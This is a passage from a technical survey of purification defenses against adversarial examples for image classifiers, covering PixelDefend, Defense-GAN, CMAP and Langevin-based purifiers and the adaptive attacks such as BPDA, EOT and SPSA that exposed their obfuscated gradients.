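Song and colleagues tested five perturbations: random noise, FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool (which repeatedly approximates the class border with straight lines to find a short way across it) and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start. They reported each defense's lowest accuracy across these five. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, at ε = 25.

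| Classifier and defense | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 lowest | Fashion-MNIST natural | Fashion-MNIST lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 92% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| ResNet, trained on BIM examples | 87% | 32% | 91% | 63% |
| ResNet with PixelDefend | 85% | 46% | 88% | 74% |
| VGG with PixelDefend | 82% | 61% | 89% | 82% |
| ResNet, trained on FGSM examples, with adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 70% | 91% | 84% |

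The abstract claims improvements from 32% to 70% and from 63% to 84% when PixelDefend is added to adversarial training. With an ordinary ResNet, PixelDefend reached 46% on CIFAR-10. The adaptive version in the last row leaves an image unchanged if it is already probable enough, which on CIFAR-10 meant a BPD below 3.2. Song and colleagues chose that threshold by testing it against attacks, and acknowledged that this version is no longer independent of the attack.

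The larger problem is that the attacks targeted the classifier alone, and the purifier then cleaned the resulting images, as in Meng and Chen's first tests of MagNet. Song and colleagues described their attacks as white-box, but meant only that the attacker had access to the classifier's weights.

The PixelDefend paper considered an attack on the whole system and gave three reasons to think it impractical. First, when all of PixelDefend's steps were chained into one differentiable network, the gradients vanished, and BIM returned images identical to the originals after about ten hours of computing for 100 images. Second, the failure of L-BFGS-B suggested that gradients through PixelCNN were of little use. Third, because the purifier and the classifier had been trained separately, a change that makes an image more probable should have little to do with one that makes the classifier fail, so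 fooling both at once should be hard. The paper promised a code release and invited others to attack the defense.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

These reasons explain why adversarial examples are hard to find, but they do not imply that few exist. Athalye and colleagues centred their study on this distinction. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design deprives the attacker of useful gradients, and described three ways this happens.

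Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the defense rounds pixel values, and rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices at test time, so a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a network many times in a row, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 3,072 steps shrank the gradient by only 10%, it would end up about 10¹⁴⁰ times smaller. Athalye and colleagues placed PixelDefend in this last group, although its choice of the single most probable value also has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

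They listed five signs that a defense is hiding its gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images, although it could replace each image with a completely different one.
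- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

One defense in their study, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network. PixelDefend's original evaluation shows the same sign. The attack on the whole system, including the purifier, had no effect, while attacks that ignored the purifier lowered accuracy to 46%.

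### BPDA and EOT

Let g be the purifier and f the classifier. As with MagNet's autoencoder, the gradient of f(g(x)) combines the classifier's own gradient at the purified image with J, the matrix of the purifier's derivatives. For PixelDefend, only J causes trouble. But a purifier is meant to change images very little, so g(x) ≈ x, and the function that returns its input unchanged has the identity matrix as its derivative. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) puts that matrix in place of J:

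∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x)

Each step of the attack then runs the real purifier on the current image and computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, without differentiating the purifier. It moves the unpurified image in the direction of that gradient and brings it back within the allowed perturbation budget.

Two functions can have similar values and very different derivatives, so this is not a rigorous approximation. It still works because the identity captures how the output changes over longer distances, which matters more to an attacker than the slope at one point. For example, a function that rounds to the nearest ten has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, yet raising its input by 30 raises its output by 30. Individual steps are less accurate, so the attack often needs more of them. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 iterations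 across their study.

The attack has to keep the real purifier in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend. If the substitute is the identity function, such an attack would target the unprotected classifier, much as Song and colleagues' own tests had done. The successful attack differs from those tests mainly in evaluating the gradient at the purified image instead of the unpurified one.

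The backward pass can also use functions other than the identity. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced the step function with a ramp on the backward pass. This cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from 80% to 30%, well below that of an ordinary network with adversarial training.

Randomized defenses call for Expectation Over Transformation (EOT). If the defense applies a transformation t drawn at random from a set T, the attacker raises the average loss over all draws, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

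∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ], with t drawn from T

The attacker samples several transformations at each step and averages their gradients. With ten samples, this attack reduced the accuracy of a defense that randomly switches off neurons to 0% at ε = 0.031. Another defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had attacked a small fixed set of resizing patterns, measured 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on a wider range as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. Defenders can also average over random runs to stabilize their own predictions. When a defense is both random and impossible to differentiate, attackers combine EOT with BPDA.

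### What was left of PixelDefend

PixelDefend makes no random choices, so BPDA alone was enough to break it. At ε = 0.031 (8/256), the attack reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% that Song and colleagues had reported for PixelDefend with an ordinary ResNet. When Athalye and colleagues put PixelDefend in front of a classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone.

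The two evaluations used different systems. Athalye and colleagues used a later model, PixelCNN++, because a trained copy was available, and a classifier with 95% accuracy on clean images instead of 92%. They also did not report testing the exact combination of PixelDefend and FGSM training that had scored 70%. These differences are unlikely to explain the drop from 46% to 9%, because Uesato and colleagues obtained almost the same result with a very different method.

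Their attack, SPSA, uses no gradients at all. It draws a random vector v with +1 or −1 for every colour value, runs the entire defended classifier on x + δv and x − δv, and estimates the slope from the difference:

estimate = v · [ L(x + δv) − L(x − δv) ] / 2δ

Averaging over many such vectors gives a direction for the next step. Uesato and colleagues tested SPSA on their own version of PixelDefend at ε = 8. Accuracy was 75% on adversarial examples made for the classifier alone and about 10% under SPSA. The attack was slow because every estimate requires purifying many images, and they suspected that a longer run would find more adversarial examples. They also ran SPSA on an adversarially trained network, where accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, so there is no sign that gradient masking made this network look more robust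 than it was.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, including PixelDefend. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Six of those failed completely, and the seventh, Defense-GAN, failed partially against an attack that used a change of variables.

Some researchers responded by trying to obfuscate gradients better. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, reasoned that BPDA depends on g(x) ≈ x and designed preprocessing that breaks this condition. It compresses the image, then randomly stretches and squeezes parts of it, so that many pixels move but the object stays recognizable. On 100 photographs, accuracy was still 58% under an attack combining BPDA and EOT. Qiu and colleagues also tried an attack that ignored the compression step, used EOT against the distortion alone, and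 tested each result on the full defense until one worked. This attack reduced accuracy to 8% after 10,000 rounds, which took about 20 hours.

They thought this attack required too much computation to be practical, and they could make it slower still by compressing the image several times. Athalye and colleagues reject that kind of argument, writing that if two defenses fail equally often, the one that takes ten times longer to attack is not more robust. The approach would also be hard to apply to purifiers like PixelDefend, because they are designed to return an image close to the input.

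### Do adversarial examples have to be improbable?

The attacks on PixelDefend leave open whether its founding hypothesis was wrong or only its algorithm. Song and colleagues had shown that existing attacks produce improbable images, but those attacks were not designed to avoid this. A defense against adaptive attackers requires every adversarial example within the budget to be improbable, which is a much stronger claim.

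There is good evidence for the limited claim. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a set of letter images from known fonts and transformations, so they knew the data manifold exactly. Ordinary PGD examples left the manifold almost at right angles. Projecting them back onto the part of the manifold for the original letter and font nearly always recovered the original image. An ideal purifier would therefore work very well against attacks of this kind.

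Uesato and colleagues tested the stronger claim. On CIFAR-10, a detector that rejected images above 4.68 BPD caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples and only 1% of clean images. They then added the image's negative log-likelihood under PixelCNN to the attack's objective, so that PGD searched for images that were both misclassified and probable. The detector caught 0% of these adversarial images, which were more probable under PixelCNN than the natural images they came from. This also answers the argument that fooling two separately trained models at once should be hard. With 3,072 values to adjust, an attacker can satisfy both goals even if they are unrelated. Adaptive PixelDefend looks especially vulnerable because it doesn't purify images with a low enough BPD.

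The same approach still works on much newer detectors. *TriScore* (2026) describes a detector of out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike the training data, and tests it on four networks. When the attack ignored the detector, between 16% and 77% of inputs were both misclassified and undetected, depending on the network. When the attack also tried to evade the detector, with a well-chosen weight on evasion, the range was 86% to 99%. Too much weight on evasion brought the figures back down to between 14% and 24%, so a poorly tuned adaptive attack could have made the detector look strong.

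Likelihood is an unreliable measure of normality even without an attack. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and found that the models assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers. Glow, which also computes exact likelihoods, averaged 2.39 BPD on house numbers and 3.46 on CIFAR-10 test images. PixelCNN gave the same result, and *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) later confirmed it. Song and colleagues had used house numbers as an example of data that should be unfamiliar to a digit classifier, but with a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10, most house numbers would easily pass their p-value test.

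Part of the explanation is that these models assign higher likelihoods to simple images. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. A uniformly coloured image scored 0.589 BPD under Glow, and fading a photograph towards grey made it more probable. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood. PixelDefend's objective therefore rewards removing detail as well as perturbations. The limit of 16 and the greedy search restricted this, since purified images remained less probable than clean ones on average.

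In high dimensions, an image can be more probable than the training data and still be abnormal. If 3,072 numbers come from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where all of them are zero. Yet the vector's length is almost always close to √3072, or about 55, so samples practically never land near that peak. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing whether an image's likelihood is typical rather than high. This caught several of the cases that the simpler test had missed.

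Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, trace the effect to the number of dimensions in which the data vary. They imagine a model with two clusters in three-dimensional space. The main cluster is wide in two directions and thin in one, while a spurious cluster is wide in one direction and thin in two. If the wide spread is 1, the thin spread is 0.0001, and the spurious cluster holds 0.1% of the probability, then the density at its centre is about ten times that at the main cluster's centre, although the model almost never generates a point there. They also found the paradox in diffusion models, so a better image generator does not automatically give a better test of whether an image is normal.

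Although the house numbers are not adversarial examples, they show that an abnormal image can have a high likelihood, and Uesato and colleagues' attack shows that a classifier can still get a high-likelihood image wrong. Both results could reflect flaws in the learned models. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using data whose density is known. Its two classes were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and all points on a sphere were equally probable. The trained network made no errors on 20 million random points. But an attack restricted to the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Because these adversarial examples lie on the sphere and are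 as probable as any other point there, no density test could reject them, and a perfect projection would return them unchanged.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on this data no classifier can do much better without becoming more accurate. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives only about 0.23. Real images are not spheres, but Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on learned approximations of the manifold for handwritten characters, clothing and faces. These were harder to find than ordinary ones and usually required larger changes to the image, such as removing the tail of an 8.

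*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) defends the low-density hypothesis for classifiers that fully capture the invariances of their data, such as the fact that rotating a point on a sphere never changes its class. All adversarial examples for such a classifier must lie in regions of low density. The classifier makes no mistakes on the manifold, so a perfect purifier would only have to remove off-manifold shifts. PixelDefend has to protect ordinary trained networks, which don't have this guarantee.

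## Defense-GAN: searching a generator's latent space

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the whole input with a generated image, whereas PixelDefend rewrites the input pixel by pixel. It trains a GAN on clean images, searches for the generated image closest to the input, and passes that image to the classifier. The classifier therefore only receives images that the generator can produce, whatever the attacker does to the input.

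### Finding the closest generated image

Write G(z) for the image that the generator makes from its input z, the latent code. The set of all such images is its range. Defense-GAN replaces the input x with G(z*), where z* is the code that minimizes

‖G(z) − x‖²

No formula gives z*, so Defense-GAN starts from a random code z₀ and takes L steps of gradient descent, each of size η:

zₗ₊₁ = zₗ − η · ∇_z ‖G(zₗ) − x‖²

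Because the error has many local minima, Defense-GAN repeats the search from R random starting codes and keeps the result with the smallest error. Most of the published tests used L = 200 and R = 10.

In theory, the search should not reduce natural accuracy. If a GAN has enough capacity and its training converges to the true distribution, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero. In practice, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on L and R. The table shows results on MNIST for a classifier trained on reconstructed images. The attack was FGSM with ε = 0.3, computed on a substitute network.

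| Search | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under black-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| L = 100, R = 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| L = 100, R = 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| L = 100, R = 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| L = 25, R = 10 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| L = 400, R = 10 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| L = 1600, R = 10 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

More restarts improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. With a single start, the search presumably often got stuck at a malformed or different digit. More steps kept improving accuracy on clean images, but accuracy on attacked images peaked near L = 400 and then fell. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a search that runs too long starts to reproduce the perturbation.

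A linear generator shows how this can happen. Suppose each step removes a fraction r of the remaining error in some feature of the image. After L steps, a search that starts from zero has reproduced 1 − (1 − r)ᴸ of that feature. A feature that responds strongly to the code, with r = 0.05, is almost complete after 200 steps, while a weak one, with r = 0.001, is 18% complete by then and 80% complete after 1,600. If the digit's overall shape depends on strong features and the perturbation mostly on weak ones, stopping early keeps the digit and drops much of the perturbation. The right stopping point then depends on the attack, and Samangouei and colleagues concede that L and R may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

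The error left at the end of the search can also be used to detect adversarial images, by rejecting any image whose error exceeds a threshold, as in MagNet. The detector worked best with many steps and restarts, since a poor search leaves large errors on clean images too. It could detect small perturbations only by rejecting more clean images.

The search makes classification slow. With ten restarts, a 28×28 image took 0.17 seconds on one graphics card at L = 50, and the time grew in proportion to L, reaching about 0.68 seconds at L = 200. Adding restarts increases the time less because they can run in parallel.

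### White-box results that were too good

Samangouei and colleagues expected the search to frustrate white-box attackers. An attacker who wants the gradient of the classifier's loss has to know how the final code depends on the input, and that dependence builds up over all L steps:

dzₗ₊₁/dx = (I − ηHₗ) · dzₗ/dx + 2η · Jₗᵀ

Here Jₗ is the matrix of the generator's derivatives at zₗ, and Hₗ is the matrix of second derivatives of the search error. Samangouei and colleagues described this computation as increasingly prohibitive for large L. They still ran white-box attacks and gave the attacker the random starting codes. The table compares the white-box and black-box results for FGSM at ε = 0.3, with L = 200 and R = 10. Each black-box entry gives the accuracies for two substitute networks.

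| Classifier | MNIST, white-box | MNIST, black-box | Fashion-MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8% | 93.1%, 91.4% | 87.9% | 58.6%, 47.9% |
| B | 95.6% | 90.6%, 88.4% | 62.9% | 49.4%, 37.2% |
| C | 98.9% | 93.6%, 92.2% | 89.6% | 52.9%, 48.7% |
| D | 98.0% | 92.7%, 91.6% | 87.5% | 57.8%, 40.1% |

In every row, the white-box attacker did worse than the black-box attacker despite knowing more. A white-box attacker can always train a substitute network and submit the same examples as a black-box attacker, so classifier A's true white-box accuracy on MNIST cannot be above about 91%. The reported white-box accuracy of 98.8% is close to what Defense-GAN scored on clean digits with the same L and R (98.6%, for a different classifier). The white-box attack therefore did almost nothing, which is a standard sign of obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues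 noticed another sign. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the strongest model less than 5% of the time and the weakest only 30% of the time, even though it had no limit on the size of its perturbation.

Black-box accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is low partly because the perturbation is large. At ε = 0.3, even people find the clothing hard to recognize. With a longer search and a different classifier, accuracy was 88.4% at ε = 0.1 and 51.3% at ε = 0.3.

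Samangouei and colleagues also tested Defense-GAN on classifying 64×64 photographs of celebrities as men or women. Accuracy was 91% to 93% under white-box FGSM and 75% to 82% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 95% to 97% for unprotected classifiers on clean photographs. These attacks had to differentiate through the same loop, so the same doubt applies to these figures.

### Searching the latent space for adversarial examples

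An attacker can avoid differentiating the search by searching the same space as the defender. If an adversarial image is already in the generator's range, an ideal projector will return it unchanged. Athalye and colleagues therefore looked for a code z that minimizes

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier mislabels the image. They call this change of variables reparameterization. The gradient passes through the generator only once per step, so nothing vanishes or explodes, and 50,000 steps took less than a minute per image.

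This attack found an adversarial example for every MNIST image, with an average ℓ2 distortion of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. Defense-GAN restricts the attacker to a tiny, low-dimensional part of pixel space, but with an ideal projector that restriction would increase the average distortion by less than half.

However, the examples didn't work on the real Defense-GAN, because gradient descent from random starting codes rarely returns to exactly the attacker's code. It ends at a slightly different image, and even a small shift undoes an adversarial example that barely crosses a class border.

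Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, as they had against PixelDefend. The attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55% with distortions of up to about 4.0 in ℓ2 norm. This limit is well above the 1.45 that fools an unprotected classifier on average, but below the 8.4 that an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.3 can reach. In a talk at ICML 2018, Carlini presented the remaining accuracy as an open challenge.

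Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, whose 2019 version takes up this challenge, made the latent-space attack tolerate an imprecise search. They chose the code z that maximizes

E[ m( G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖ ) ] subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ ≤ 4.0

The margin m is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class. The random vector τ is rescaled to length σ and simulates the errors that Defense-GAN makes when it searches for the code. Each step of the attack averages over 100 such vectors, which is a form of EOT. The attack produces an image whose neighbors are also misclassified, so it no longer matters much which of them Defense-GAN finds.

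With this change, Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3%, compared with 55% under BPDA at the same perturbation budget and search settings (20,000 steps). With the original 200 steps and 10 restarts, it fell to 5%. The shorter search gives more varied reconstructions, so Jalal and colleagues tried six larger values of σ, from 1 to 3.5, and chose one for each image. This gave the attacker several tries against a randomized defense, which makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is. The 3% result, however, used a single value of σ. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) accordingly describes Defense-GAN as broken.

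### Attacking and training with pairs of codes

The attack that broke Defense-GAN is a one-sided version of a more general idea. Jalal and colleagues considered a simplified defense, Invert-and-Classify, which projects the input onto the generator's range. It rejects the input if the distance between the input and its projection exceeds η, and otherwise classifies the projection.

Suppose an attacker changes a real image x into x′, at most ε away, and the defense accepts both. Their projections G(z) and G(z′) are each within η of their own input, so by the triangle inequality they are at most 2η + ε apart. Every successful attack therefore corresponds to a pair of nearby generated images with different labels. To find the worst such pair, Jalal and colleagues solve

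maximize L( f(G(z)), f(G(z′)) ) over z and z′, subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

They call this attack "overpowered" because the attacker can choose both images, and neither has to be close to a real one. If even the best pair changes the classifier's output very little, no attack on Invert-and-Classify can change it more, however badly gradient descent performs the projection.

A bad pair does not necessarily give a working attack. On the celebrity photographs, 57% of the valid pairs received different labels, but none of the images changed the label when Jalal and colleagues ran them through the whole defense. Their claim that the attack reduces Invert-and-Classify to 0% accuracy seems to apply to a defense with exact projection.

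The pairs were more useful for training. Jalal and colleagues started with an MNIST classifier adversarially trained using Mądry and colleagues' method. They found 50 bad pairs, took one training step to make the classifier's outputs on each pair agree, ran five more epochs of ordinary adversarial training, and repeated the cycle about ten times. Their generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder trained so that random codes also decode to plausible images. After training, the classifier works without any projection. The table compares its accuracy under 40-step PGD with that of TRADES, a form of adversarial training that tries to balance natural and robust accuracy.

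| ℓ2 budget | Adversarial training | TRADES | Training with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.9% | 91.9% | 96.3% |
| 2.5 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 95.2% |

All three classifiers were trained against a budget of 1.5. The third lost only one percentage point when the budget rose to 2.5, which is suspicious because a much larger budget should make attacks noticeably more successful. Increasing PGD to 100 steps changed the figures by less than a point, but more steps don't help if the gradients are misleading. An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as the SPSA attack on PixelDefend, would be a better check.

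On the celebrity photographs, training with pairs cut the share of valid pairs with different labels from 57% to 22%. Many of the pairs differed in small but meaningful ways, such as facial hair or wider eyes. Some of the label changes may therefore have been reasonable, and a classifier that learns to ignore such differences could lose information it needs.

### What an ideal projector leaves unsolved

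Adversarial images in the generator's range limit any defense that projects onto that range. Suppose a real image x is at most η from the range and the attacker may move it by ε. If the classifier mislabels any range image within ε of x, the attack succeeds. The defense is guaranteed to work if the classifier is right on every range image within 2ε + η of x. The η term allows for the generator's imperfect fit, and for an exact manifold the distance is 2ε. An ideal projector removes the need for robustness to changes that leave the range, but the classifier must still be robust to changes within it.

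Stutz and colleagues linked this remaining part to ordinary generalization. In their experiments, classifiers that generalized better to new images were also more robust to on-manifold attacks, and training on such attacks improved generalization. This makes sense because an adversarial image on the true manifold is a normal image that the classifier gets wrong, and more training data or a better classifier can reduce such errors.

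Mathematicians have proved that such errors must exist for some kinds of data, but not for all. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable when data are spread in certain ways, such as over a high-dimensional cube with bounded class densities. It also cites a result that they are avoidable if each class occupies a sufficiently small region. Real images may well satisfy that condition, but ordinary classifiers still make on-manifold errors.

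Newer attacks are designed to find these errors. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) describes an attack that suppresses the off-manifold part of the perturbation as it runs, while staying within the usual budget. Its examples are meant to transfer between networks, but such perturbations would also be harder for a purifier to remove.

Restricting an attack to images a generator can produce also limits the attacker. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that a generator with k latent numbers can reach at most a k-dimensional set of images, which may contain no adversarial image close to a given photograph. Its attack therefore adds the difference between two generated images, G(z₁) − G(z₂), to the original photograph, which lets the perturbation vary in up to 2k dimensions. Defenders face the same difficulty,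 because a generator that can't produce an image close to a photograph can't reconstruct that photograph for the classifier.

### Why one connected latent space doesn't fit separate classes

A standard GAN draws its codes from a single Gaussian distribution, which covers one connected region. The generator is a continuous function, so the images it can produce also form a connected set. But real images of different classes may form separate sets, with no natural images between them. If the code moves gradually from one that gives a 3 to one that gives an 8, the image also changes gradually and has to pass through shapes that are neither digit. The generator's range therefore includes intermediate images that the real data don't contain.

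Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) proved this as a theorem in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*. Suppose the codes come from a mixture of n_Z Gaussians and the data manifold has n_X pieces, which lie far apart compared with the noise in the data. Then there is a density threshold λ* at which the regions of high data density keep the classes separate. If n_Z < n_X, the regions where the generator's density is at least λ* cannot have the same number of pieces as those for the data. Some images therefore have a density of at least λ* under the generator but not under the real data, and a search of the latent space can end at one of them.

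Jang and colleagues illustrated the problem with points on simple curves in the plane, such as two interlocking half-circles. One type of generator had a separate Gaussian for each class, and the other had one Gaussian fewer. They moved points 0.2 off their curve, at right angles to it, and measured how far each projection was from the original point.

| Data | Too few Gaussians | One Gaussian per class |
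|---|---|---|
| Two half-circles | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Three spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Two concentric circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

With too few Gaussians, points ended up, on average, at least three times as far from the originals as the perturbation had moved them. Jang and colleagues found that some searches failed because they began near the wrong curve and settled there, while others ended on a bridge between the curves. Only the second kind of failure is due to topology. The generators with one Gaussian per class also had a starting point for every class, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the bridges. Bad starts probably also explain much of Defense-GAN's poor accuracy with a single restart.

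*MAD-VAE* (2020) describes a VAE purifier that uses some of this class-aware training. But matching the number of pieces isn't enough, because Gilmer and colleagues' classifier still had adversarial examples on two separate spheres. The theorem also doesn't show that an attacker with a small budget can steer the search onto a bridge. The topological mismatch is best seen as a source of error in addition to the classifier's own mistakes within the range.

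### Photographs and newer generators

Samangouei and colleagues never showed that Defense-GAN works on CIFAR-10, and later evidence suggests that it would lose too much accuracy on clean images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a latent search with a more modern GAN in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.8% on clean images and 40.8% on PGD examples computed against the classifier alone, so reconstruction lowered accuracy far more than the attack did.

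They blame the GAN's irregular latent space, which makes the search unstable. The generator's limited variety may also contribute. *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) describes mode collapse, in which a GAN keeps producing a few convincing kinds of image and fails to cover the rest of its training data. The search can't reconstruct an image of a kind the generator never learned to make.

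Researchers who edit photographs with GANs face the same search problem, which they call inversion. According to the survey *Image Inversion* (2025), predicting the code with a trained encoder is fast, optimizing the code for each image reproduces the image more faithfully, and hybrid methods do both. Some methods enlarge the latent space of StyleGAN, a generator known for realistic photographs, so that its output can match more detail. A purifier needs to reproduce enough detail for the classifier to recognize the object, but not so much that it also reproduces the perturbation, so an inversion method that is better for editing isn't necessarily better for defense.

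The 2020 paper *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* avoids the reconstruction problem by studying a case where the image manifold is available. It uses StyleGAN to approximate the manifold of a subset of ImageNet photographs, then projects those photographs onto the generator's range to create a new dataset. This is useful for studying on-manifold attacks, but a deployed purifier would have to handle the original photographs.

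Recent latent-search defenses mostly use other generators. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) presents a method for cleaning images for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The method measures a diffusion model's error in reconstructing an image's latent code, then adjusts the code until the error falls below a threshold. It thus minimizes the leftover error, which Defense-GAN used to reject images.

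Zhang and colleagues built their main defense, CMAP, on a consistency model, which is related to diffusion models and turns noise into an image in a single step. For each input, CMAP optimizes several codes so that the images they generate match the input in pixel values and local structure. The classifier then labels each generated image, and CMAP uses the most common label.

Unlike a GAN's short code, a consistency model's code has as many numbers as the image. The model can reproduce almost any image, and Zhang and colleagues warn that after too many steps the output may become identical to the attacked input. To counter this, they add a penalty that keeps the mean and variance of the codes close to those of the original noise. Without the penalty, robust accuracy dropped significantly. On CIFAR-10, the full method had 88.7% natural accuracy and 74.6% accuracy under PGD with EOT at ε =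 8/255. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it had 61.9% natural accuracy and 39.9% accuracy under the attack at ε = 4/255, while the classifier without purification had 78.6% natural accuracy.

These robust accuracies deserve the same suspicion as Defense-GAN's original ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient-based attacks can't easily reach the latent codes, and their PGD attack took its gradients from a simulated diffusion process instead of the actual latent search. They also designed an attack for CMAP that searches the latent space for adversarial images, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 68% under this attack. But the attack raises the classifier's loss on the attacked image itself and doesn't account for the different image that CMAP will produce from it. Athalye and colleagues' first attack on Defense-GAN had the same flaw and also failed against the real system until Jalal and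 colleagues added noise.

In the CMAP paper's own tests, CMAP's accuracy under AutoAttack was 78.7% at ε = 8/255 and 80.7% at ε = 16/255. The difference is within the margin of error, but it looks like a warning sign because doubling the perturbation budget should have made the attack far more successful. In the same test, the accuracy of three diffusion-based purifiers fell from between 65% and 71% to between 21% and 34%.

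## Short Langevin sampling with energy-based and score models

Energy-based purifiers adjust the input's pixels in small, partly random steps towards more probable images, whereas Defense-GAN discards the input and classifies a generated image instead. They move every pixel at every step, while PixelDefend edits the input one value at a time in a set order.

### The density and the Langevin update

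Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, write the density of an energy-based model with energy U as

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−U(x)) dx

Dividing by Z makes the total probability equal one. Computing Z would require integrating over every possible image, which is infeasible in 3,072 dimensions. Langevin sampling doesn't need Z because it uses only the gradient of log p(x). Since log p(x) = −U(x) − log Z and Z is the same for every image, the gradient is ∇log p(x) = −∇U(x), which backpropagation computes easily.

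Langevin dynamics repeats the update

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + τ · ξₖ

The gradient term moves the image towards lower energy. The last term adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to every pixel, which stops the image from settling at the nearest energy minimum. The factors τ²/2 and τ balance the two terms so that, with enough small steps, the images end up distributed according to p, whatever the starting image. A purifier starts the chain at the attacked image and has to stop before the chain erases the original class along with the attack.

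Suppose a pixel on a 0-to-1 scale normally varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its energy is (x − 0.50)² / (2 · 0.05²). An attacker has raised it to 0.53, where the energy gradient is 0.03/0.0025 = 12. With τ = 0.01, the value that Hill and colleagues used, the gradient term lowers the pixel by 0.00005 × 12 = 0.0006. If the random draw is 0.4, the noise raises the pixel by 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, and the new value is 0.5334.

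This step moved the pixel further from 0.50. But the noise averages out over many runs, and the gradient term removes an average of 2% of the remaining shift per step. Ten steps remove about 18% of the attacker's change, and 100 steps remove about 87%. In a real image the rate depends on the direction of the change, and a perturbation that barely changes the energy lasts much longer.

### MALADE: Langevin steps from a denoiser

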